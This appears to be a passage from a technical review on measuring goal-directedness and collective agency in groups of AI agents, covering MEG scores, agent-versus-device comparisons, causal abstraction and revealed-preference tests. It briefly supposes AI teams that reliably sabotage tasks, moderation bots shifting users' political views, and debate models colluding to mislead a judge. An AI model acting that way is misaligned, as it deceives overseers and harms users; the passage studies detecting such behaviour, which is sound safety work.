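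| Inside the boundary | $A^*$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both workers | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Workers and orchestrator | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Workers, orchestrator and memory | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Workers, orchestrator, memory and tool | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Memory alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Krakauer and colleagues' procedure places the tool inside the agent, because including it raises individuality and removes environmental determination. If we start from the two workers, including the orchestrator or the memory adds nothing, because comparing the workers' reports already reveals the instruction. Dividing by the number of components would instead favour the memory alone or the orchestrator alone, and a file that nobody edits gets a perfect score for persistence.

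Intervention gives a more sensible picture of the memory. If an experimenter changes the orchestrator's instruction, the orchestrator soon rereads the old one and the team recovers, but changing the memory alters the team's behaviour permanently. If the experimenter sets every component at random before each round, adding the memory to the workers and orchestrator raises $A^*$ from 1 bit to 2. The tool still adds 1 bit because the workers report its answers.

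The Markov blanket depends on which components the analyst places inside it. If only the two workers are inside, the blanket consists of the orchestrator and the tool, and the memory is part of the environment. If the orchestrator is also inside, the blanket consists of the memory and the tool. If the memory is inside as well, only the tool remains in the blanket. A separate team that uses the same tool would also have that tool in its blanket, so the two teams' boundaries would overlap.

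Under integrated information theory, no unit would be larger than a single component, because influence runs only from the memory and the tool towards the workers. If the workers' reports changed the memory, which then changed later instructions, the orchestrator, workers and memory would form a loop and could count as one unit. The tool would stay outside that unit as long as nothing the team did affected its answers.

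## Measuring how far a group's behaviour is aimed at a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's standard of successful prediction into a score for a system's policy. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance an analyst can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The paper's examples are single agents, but the calculation also works for a group if the analyst treats the members' simultaneous actions as one choice.

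### A mouse looking for cheese

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal chance, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence.
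3. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and measure how far it beats random guessing.

For a single decision $d$ made after seeing $s$, the policies in step 2 have the form

$$\hat\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the policy is random. As $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rarer, especially costly ones. If the system really follows policy $\pi$ and has $|D|$ options, its score is

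$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \hat\pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|D|}\right].$$

If there are several decisions, the analyst adds up these terms.

The best prediction for this mouse is that it will go towards the cheese 80% of the time, which scores −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. Predicting 90% would score only 0.21 bits. Predicting 100% would score minus infinity, because the mouse sometimes does what that prediction rules out. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit.

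A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they suggest an analyst could add a minus sign. Without the minus sign, a group of agents that reliably sabotages its task scores as high as a group that reliably completes it.

### Searching for an unknown goal

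Analysts often suspect that a system has a goal but don't know what it is. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose target variables, consider every utility function over them, and keep the highest score. For example, someone who thinks that a group of moderation bots is shifting users' political views, but doesn't know in which direction, could choose those views as the target variables.

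They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The scores below are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Size of goal | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
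| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies reach the goal and success is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better than the actual reward does.

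In the first row, the search should have found a score of at least 37.8, since the neural network it used to represent possible rewards could presumably represent the actual one. Such a search can miss the best goal, so a score for an unknown goal is only a lower bound.

The other experiment added random moves. With one move in ten chosen at random, the score for the actual reward was 2.4, and with half chosen at random it was 0.20. The scores for an unknown goal were 26.1 and 2.9. The very low scores probably arise because MEG is based on a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than harmless ones, while these agents made both equally often. A group of AI agents that fails at random, for example because messages get lost, could score low for the same reason.

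MEG also requires the analyst to run different policies in the system's environment, so recordings alone are not enough.

### The joint action as one decision

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Their goal is an even sum when a random signal shows 0 and an odd sum when it shows 1. Agent 1 chooses at random. Agent 2 sees the signal and agent 1's choice, and always picks the number that achieves the goal.

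To score the group, we treat the pair of choices as one decision with four options. Two of the four pairs match any given signal. The least committed policy that always succeeds gives each of those pairs a probability of one half, while random guessing gives each a quarter. The joint score is $\log_2 \tfrac12 - \log_2 \tfrac14 = 1$ bit.

Agent 1 alone scores 0 bits. Agent 2 will complete the match whatever agent 1 does, so assuming that agent 1 wants a match doesn't help predict its choice. Agent 2 alone scores 1 bit, because only one of its two options completes the match. The joint score is therefore no evidence of a collective agent, since a coin and one agent with a goal are enough to produce it.

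Now suppose both agents see a coin toss that the analyst doesn't record. Agent 1 shows the result of the toss, and agent 2 shows the same value if the signal is 0 and the opposite value if it is 1. Together they always match the signal, so the joint score is still 1 bit. But if the analyst sets either agent's choice without knowing the result of the toss, the pair matches the signal half the time, whichever value the analyst picks. Neither agent's choice seems to matter, so each scores 0.

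| Version | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both as one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 completes the match | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both use an unrecorded coin | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both use a recorded coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, each agent scores 1 bit by itself once the analyst records the coin. Without that record, the goal seems to belong only to the group. With AI agents, a private message or a shared random seed could have the same effect as the coin, so an analyst who finds a goal only at the group level should check for these before concluding that the group is an agent.

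Treating the joint action as one decision also assumes that the members pool what they know. If they can't, the group may score low because of poor communication, even if every member wants the same outcome. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten agents with four options each have more than a million joint actions. The maximum score rises too, from 2 bits for one such agent to 20 bits for ten, so an analyst comparing groups of different sizes should divide each score by its maximum.

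### Comparison with policies trained on sampled rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for a particular goal. They ask whether a policy looks like one that was optimised for some reward. They draw reward functions at random, find a good policy for each, and compare these with policies drawn at random:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimised for a sampled reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{drawn at random})}.$$

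These probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds. If the classifier gives a policy a probability $p$ of being optimised, then $G = p/(1-p)$. For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. In a stricter version, they use rewards that apply to only a few states, because almost any behaviour can be optimal for a complicated enough reward.

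In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Optimised policies stayed in the same state less often and tended to keep more states within reach. This fits Turner and colleagues' earlier finding that optimal policies tend to preserve a wide range of options.

Results were less encouraging in a simulated taxi game, where Xu and Rivera altered trained policies by replacing the "stay still" action with a move half the time. The classifier placed these altered policies even more firmly among those trained on sampled rewards. Random changes are unlikely to make a policy better at pursuing a reward, so the classifier had probably learned to detect movement rather than goals. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive.

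They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, with feedback on one, ten or all of the tokens (pieces of text) in each answer. A classifier using the model's internal activations could separate the three cases, even on a second set of problems. This shows that sparse feedback affects the model's activations in a detectable way, but a model trained on sparse feedback doesn't necessarily have a goal.

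To adapt this method to groups, a researcher could train some teams on a shared reward and others on a separate reward for each member, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Members of teams with a shared reward might also copy each other more or send more messages. A classifier that relied on those habits would repeat the taxi mistake, so the researcher would need to test it on teams that have the same habits but no shared reward.

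### Whether agents use the abilities they have

A system that never reaches a goal may be incapable rather than uninterested. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

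In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but every measurement is noisy. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 17 cm but it averages 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's measuring skill by asking it only to find the height of one block. They tested eight models, most from 2024, in March and April 2025, so the scores may not hold for current models. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling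 models to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but they still didn't use their abilities fully.

The score ranked the models in roughly the same order across four tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by performance. This is good evidence that the score measures something other than skill. But the score covers only goals that the researchers put in the prompt. A model that cut its work short because its training rewarded brief answers would seem to lack direction, even though it was pursuing another goal.

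An analyst could test a group's members separately, calculate what they could achieve by combining their abilities, and compare that with what the group does. The pair that matches the signal would score the full 1.0, because it always succeeds and random choices succeed half the time. Its MEG score is 1 bit, half the maximum, because there are two ways to succeed.

The main difficulty is that groups can fail because of poor coordination. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model knows how to combine the parts of a task, and their logs support this for single models. In a group, that knowledge may be spread across members who have to share it. An analyst would need to test communication as a separate ability. Otherwise, a team that wants to finish a project but keeps losing track of who is doing what would look unmotivated.

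### Goals that fit any behaviour

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that every system can look as though it has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero.

MEG handles the zero reward well, giving it a score of 0 because the least committed policy is to choose at random when every action is equally good. It handles goals that describe the system's own actions less well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility function can reward exactly the actions the policy takes. They advise choosing targets that exclude those actions, and say that calculating how far a language model is directed towards its own text wouldn't reveal much.

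This advice is hard to apply to PARITY, because its agents do nothing except show values. The goal of keeping the sum's parity unchanged scores 1 bit by the same calculation as the matching task, although it only restates the rule. Another option is to penalise complicated goals, but that wouldn't remove this one, because it is very simple. Jørgensen and colleagues mention an earlier method by Orseau and colleagues that infers from behaviour how far a system is a goal-directed agent and gives simpler goals more weight.

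### Scores that depend on the analyst's choices

In the matching task, an analyst who doesn't record the signal sees all four pairs of choices equally often, and the joint score falls from 1 bit to 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends heavily on the chosen variables. They treat a high score as evidence of a goal and a low score as a lack of evidence. A low score may only mean that the analyst recorded the wrong variables.

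The score also depends on which situations occur. If an analyst records only one run of PARITY, and the sum is even throughout, the goal of an even sum scores 1 bit. Over many runs from random starts, it scores 0. Flipping one agent's value would reveal, within a single run, that it was a mistake to attribute this goal to the group.

Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable because whether a system is an agent depends on four commitments: where to draw its boundary, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, Agent 2 in the matching task adapts if adapting means changing its choice with the signal, but not if it means changing its rule. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

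Abel and colleagues are probably right that there is no score without such commitments, but calling the choice "arbitrary" goes too far. A train's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, and we can still measure it wrongly. Once an analyst has fixed the members, variables and possible goals, the data determine the score. Abel and colleagues suggest that analysts could choose among frames by how well each one predicts or explains, the standard MEG already applies to goals.

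### How precisely a goal can be known

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0, but they object that it would still count as directed towards cheese, because 0 is also the highest score possible there. It is the highest, but that only means we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour in this grid what it wants. Agent 1's behaviour in the matching task is equally uninformative, because agent 2 always compensates for it.

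Their objection about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. In a related result, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG score is at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. If a team of AI agents can affect a company's profit only through the software it releases, the team's score for releasing software will be at least as high as its score for profit, so MEG can't show that profit is the team's ultimate goal.

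Changing the circumstances can settle some of these questions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a language-model agent had to reach a target in a grid. The agent did worse on harder grids but coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same, as we would expect if it was aiming at the target. But irrelevant objects that resembled goals also affected it, so the target didn't fully explain its behaviour.

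Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that MEG can handle several agents. If two mice choose at the same time and each responds to the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual calculation doesn't work. Treating the two choices as one decision removes the loop but doesn't give a score for each mouse, so a shared goal could still be hard to distinguish from one mouse's goal.

They recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, where an observer can look for signs such as persistence without measuring goals. This is useful, but the observer still has to decide what the agents are persistently trying to do. If a team keeps restoring a file that someone keeps deleting, it may be trying to preserve the file or to finish a project that needs it. To help tell which, the observer could finish the project for the team, delete the file again and see whether the team restores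 it.

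## Comparing a one-agent model of a group with a many-agent model

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much assuming a goal improves predictions of behaviour over random guessing. Modelling a group as separate agents can also beat random guessing. An analyst who suspects a collective agent therefore needs to test whether modelling the group as one agent predicts its behaviour better than modelling each member, or equally well with less effort.

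A summary of the members can't carry more information about the group's future than their complete states do. So if accuracy is the only criterion, a complete and correct model of the members will always do at least as well as a one-agent model of the group. If this showed that the group isn't an agent, it would also show that people aren't agents, because a complete model of someone's neurons would predict their behavior at least as well as their beliefs and desires do.

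The comparison therefore has to include the practical difficulties of a many-agent model, which has more unknown quantities to estimate from limited data. Jørgensen and colleagues add that working out how all the members will respond to each other may take too much computing, and that the members may be a black box, so nobody can simulate a new intervention on them. A one-agent model of a country also lets an analyst ask how it would react to another country's policy without first working out what every citizen would do.

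### Agents and devices

Bayesian statistics charges for unknown quantities automatically. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible behaviours, so it gives less to the one that actually occurs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use this to compare two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal. If both are equally likely at the start,

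$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}},$$

where $M_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals and error rates, and $M_{\text{device}}$ is the average over possible rules.

A triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move based on its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path in nats, so a lower score means a better fit.

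| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path that changed direction looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals occasionally, which lowered its score from 92.1 to 30.3. A one-agent model of a team of AI agents would also need to allow goal switches if the team finishes one project and starts another.

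The result depends on how the analyst measures simplicity. Suppose the possible devices include every computer program, and the analyst penalises only a program's length. One of those programs can plan towards any goal it is given, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising running time, which increases the penalty for describing an agent this way. They accept that the result also depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

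### A worked comparison for two agents

The matching task, in which a random signal determines whether two agents' numbers should have an even or an odd sum, shows what happens when we apply this method to a group. Suppose agent 1 ignores the signal and shows 1 three times in four, while agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and always completes the match. An analyst who doesn't know this compares four models:

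- **One agent.** The pair pursues a match with an unknown error rate and has no preference between the two pairs of values that achieve it.
- **Full table.** After each signal, each of the four pairs has its own unknown probability.
- **Separate responses.** Each agent has an unknown probability of showing 1 after each signal, and neither responds to the other.
- **Coin and helper.** Agent 1 tosses a coin of unknown bias, and agent 2 pursues a match with an unknown error rate.

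If every value of an unknown probability is equally likely at the start, and all $T$ rounds succeed, Orseau and colleagues' formula for the one-agent model gives

$$M_{\text{one agent}} = \left(\tfrac12\right)^T \times \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

The first factor reflects the two ways to match in each round, and the second accounts for the error rate being unknown in advance. After 8 rounds, their product is 1/2,304. Its negative base-2 logarithm, 11.2 bits, measures how surprising the behaviour is under the model. The table gives the surprise for every model, assuming that both signals come up equally often and agent 1 shows 1 in exactly three-quarters of the rounds after each signal.

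| Model | 8 rounds | 160 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 11.2 bits | 167.3 bits |
| Full table | 14.3 bits | 156.2 bits |
| Separate responses | 17.3 bits | 271.8 bits |
| Coin and helper | 11.1 bits | 140.7 bits |
| Random guessing | 16.0 bits | 320.0 bits |

After 8 rounds, the one-agent model beats the full table by odds of 8.5 to 1, a ratio called a Bayes factor. After 160 rounds, the full table leads by more than 2,000 to 1, because there is then enough data to show that agent 1 prefers 1. The one-agent model beats the separate-responses model at both points, so an analyst who compared only those two would report a collective agent. The coin-and-helper model, which describes how the group actually works, ties with the one-agent model after 8 rounds and leads it by about 27 bits after 160. A one-agent model therefore has to beat the best available model of the members, including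 models in which they respond to each other.

### Inferring teams from behaviour

A single model can also include the choice between one agent and several. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) did this for groups of three hunters on a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag took at least two hunters, who split 20 points.

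The model assigns a probability to each way of dividing the hunters into teams. Members of a team plan as if a single "team-agent" controlled them all to maximize their total reward, and each then carries out their part. A hunter outside the team plans for their own reward and treats the others' behaviour as part of the environment. After each move, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the team structures that made the move likely.

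Shum and colleagues showed nine scenes to 37 people, who judged which hunters were cooperating and predicted their next moves. The model's judgments closely followed the participants', and a single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned to a hare at the last minute, and the participants' judgments and the model's both changed. The model also matched people's predictions better than a standard model in which hunters anticipate each other but never plan jointly.

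This shows that the model's inferences about teams resemble people's, but not that those inferences are correct. People may see cooperation where there is none, and in one scene they were quicker than the model to do so. The method also scales poorly. Three hunters can form teams in five ways and ten agents in 115,975, even before an analyst considers what each team expects the others to do.

### Changing how actions affect the world

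All of these comparisons use only what a system actually did. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this evidence can make an accident look like a goal. A rock just the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

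Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change these probabilities, which they call mechanisms, and let the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse goes left. If the ice usually sends the mouse opposite to the direction it chooses, it also reverses its choice.

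A further intervention separates the mouse's ends from its means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm runs such tests on every pair of variables while holding all the others fixed. It then labels some variables as decisions and others as goals, and assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the right agents under several assumptions, including that every agent always responds optimally and learns of every change.

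By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. The same applies to an AI system that no longer learns after training. An analyst studying a team of AI agents would have to decide whether the developer who adjusts the team is part of the system.

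MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. The recorded variables must also include the goals. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a variable can change which of the others count as decisions or goals.

For groups, the main difficulty is that the algorithm merges agents that share a goal. When a human and a robot both want to satisfy the human's preferences, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. But someone looking for collective agency wants to know whether two agents with a common goal make up one agent.

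### When a shared goal is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues answer this with a causal game, a causal model in which agents make some of the decisions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both currently choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck there. A single agent choosing both numbers would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model rules out an outcome that can occur, so the two agents don't form a collective agent, even though their goals are identical.

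If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the one-agent model is correct. Whether a group is one agent can therefore depend on what its members want and on how they reason about each other.

The general test is causal abstraction, which asks whether a simpler causal model gives the same answers as a detailed one under matching interventions. The analyst supplies two translations. One, $\tau$, turns the members' values $V$ into the group's values $V^*$, and the other, $\omega$, turns an intervention $z$ on the members into an intervention on the group. The one-agent model is valid if

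$$P_{\text{members}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \mathrm{do}(z)\big) = P_{\text{group}}\big(V^* \mid \mathrm{do}(\omega(z))\big)$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, including no intervention at all. If the members could settle into several stable outcomes, the two models must agree on the whole set.

The group is then an agent with utility function $U$ if its policy is rational for $U$ in every setting of the other mechanisms. To be a non-trivial agent, it must also adopt different policies in at least two settings, since any group is an agent with a constant utility function. The two agents in the coordination game meet this condition when they reason as first movers, because their choices change with the payoffs.

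### Actor and critic

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, pass the test. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor optimizes only for a high prediction and the critic only for an accurate one, so neither optimizes for the reward itself.

Suppose a good state brings a reward 90% of the time and a bad state 10%. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.8, and action 0 with probability 0.3. The critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for action 1 and 0.34 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the predictions swap too, and the actor chooses action 0, just as a single agent that wanted the reward would.

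Kenton and colleagues suggested that this one-agent description was accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it for a single decision, assuming the critic's predictions are exactly right. The result matters for safety because an analyst who models only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world, although the whole system clearly does.

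The one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it cannot represent interventions on the critic. If someone tampers with the critic's predictions, the actor will follow the altered predictions and the system will stop pursuing the reward, so the system behaves as one agent only under changes made outside it.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes in how anything else works. Any change in the group's circumstances corresponds to some change at the level of the members, so if the members' policies stay the same, the group's policy does too.

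The proof also requires that every intervention in the one-agent model correspond to a real intervention on the members, and that the model not merge different inputs to the group's decision. To see why merging matters, suppose a team always accepts requests from customers and always refuses requests from strangers. If the one-agent model records both as "requests", the team will appear to become more generous whenever customers write more often, even though its policy hasn't changed.

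This result is useful for groups of simple programs with fixed rules, but it doesn't cover agents that learn from repeated experience, where a collective agent is a more realistic worry. Jørgensen and colleagues call the result a first example and want a fuller theory of when collective agency can and can't emerge.

### Countries as agents

Exact agreement is rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a one-agent model can come to matching a many-agent model. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point but dislikes the world total. An intervention makes some citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

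The simplified model treats each country as one agent with the same kind of preferences. Its pollution level is

$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c Q,$$

where $Q$ is the world total, $\alpha_c$ measures how much country $c$ wants to pollute, and $\delta_c$ measures how strongly it cuts back when the total rises. The researchers estimated $\delta_c$ for the first two voting rules below by changing citizens' preferences only in other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to turn changes in the citizens into values of $\alpha_c$, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline prediction was that the interventions would have no effect.

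| Voting rule | Error of baseline | Error of one-agent model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility, so the one-agent model is exactly right by construction, and the remaining error comes from fitting it. The one-agent model's success under median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

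A random dictator is one citizen, drawn by lot, who decides for the whole country. A one-agent model of the country fails because the same intervention has different effects depending on who is drawn. But after the draw, the country pursues the dictator's goal with perfect consistency. An analyst who knew who the dictator was could treat the country as one agent, so the model's poor score is due at least as much to missing information as to a lack of agency.

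The good scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Setting $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$ reproduces any five pollution levels exactly. The network can output a new $\alpha_c$ for every country after every intervention, so it could fit any outcome that depends predictably on the citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries behave rationally. It also has about 260,000 adjustable weights, while 3,000 numbers, three per citizen, describe everyone's preferences. The one-agent model may be faster to use once trained, but it isn't simpler if we count the translation.

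Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows that an analyst can fit a one-agent model and check it on new interventions. A stricter check would change preferences in one country and hold $\alpha_c$ fixed in the other four. Pollution levels in those four would then have to follow the straight lines in the formula, with no network to adjust them. Comparing the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming goals, would show whether treating countries as agents helps.

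### Proposals for language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues haven't yet applied the method to language-model agents. They think groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning may be a good place to experiment before real-world applications. One application they suggest for language models is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge find the truth. Debate is meant to be safe because the models are opponents. If they colluded, they could become one agent with some other aim, such as getting the judge to accept a convenient falsehood. A proof that they can't form a collective agent would therefore be valuable, but the existing proof covers only members with fixed policies.

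Another proposal is to test groups that coordinate through messages, a shared memory or a shared environment, and to use measures of goal-directedness to identify what the group is pursuing. Real agents rarely respond perfectly to each other, so the test can use a looser standard of rationality, such as choosing a nearly optimal action. For large systems, an analyst could treat each agent's whole policy as a single move in a smaller game.

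The framework describes agents that have settled into stable policies. Learning agents may never settle, and can keep cycling through the same strategies as each reacts to the others. Adapting the method to such groups would require a model of how they learn.

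## Testing whether a group's choices are consistent enough for one agent

An analyst who compares a one-agent model with a many-agent model has to propose a goal or a range of possible goals. Without proposing any goal, economists can test whether a set of choices is consistent enough for a single goal to explain it. If a group's choices fail such a test, a one-agent model with a fixed goal can't be exactly right.

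### Majority votes that go in circles

The simplest requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who chooses a over b and b over c also chooses a over c. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example in which every member of a group meets this requirement, but the group doesn't when it votes on two options at a time. Agent 1 ranks the three options a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b.

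| Vote | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | a | a |
| b or c | b | b | c | b |
| a or c | a | c | c | c |

Suppose a group chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. No utility function can produce these choices, because a would have to be worth more than b, b more than c, and c more than a. An outsider could also exploit the group. If the group starts with b, it will pay a little to swap b for a, then a for c, then c for b, and end up with b again and less money.

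Random errors don't explain the cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) considers an analyst who pools the choices of three such people and treats them as one person's. That person seems to choose a over b two-thirds of the time and b over c two-thirds of the time, but a over c only one-third of the time. Someone who usually chose the better option but sometimes made a mistake would choose a over c at least half the time.

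With three members and three options, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle like this. A group that decides every vote by tossing a coin would also avoid a cycle three times in four, so avoiding one with three options is weak evidence that a group chooses like a single agent. With ten options, a coin-tossing group would avoid a cycle only about once in ten million times.

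The result depends on the group's decision rule as well as its members. If agent 1 decides everything, the same three agents make perfectly consistent choices as a group, but only because those choices are agent 1's.

### The generalized axiom of revealed preference

Many decisions involve dividing a budget rather than choosing between two options. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing AI systems on such decisions with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because the test needs no correct answers to compare them with. Suppose a system buys the bundle of goods $x_t$ at prices $p_t$. If it could have afforded another bundle $x_s$, its choice reveals that it likes $x_t$ at least as much. These comparisons can form chains. GARP requires that if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or through a chain, then

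$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s.$$

In other words, when the system bought $x_s$, the bundle it prefers must not have been cheaper.

Suppose a team of two AI agents has a monthly budget of 10 to spend on computing and testing. Agent 1 wants only computing, and agent 2 wants only testing.

| Month | Price of computing | Price of testing | Computing bought | Testing bought | Cost of the other month's bundle |
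|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 units | 4 units | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 units | 2 units | 8 |

In month 1, the team could have bought month 2's bundle for 8, so it revealed a preference for month 1's bundle. In month 2, it revealed the opposite preference, which violates GARP. Each agent is perfectly consistent because it buys as much of its favourite good as it can. The team is inconsistent because agent 1 controlled 2 of the 10 in month 1 and 8 of the 10 in month 2.

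By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good explains all of them. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of choices,

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

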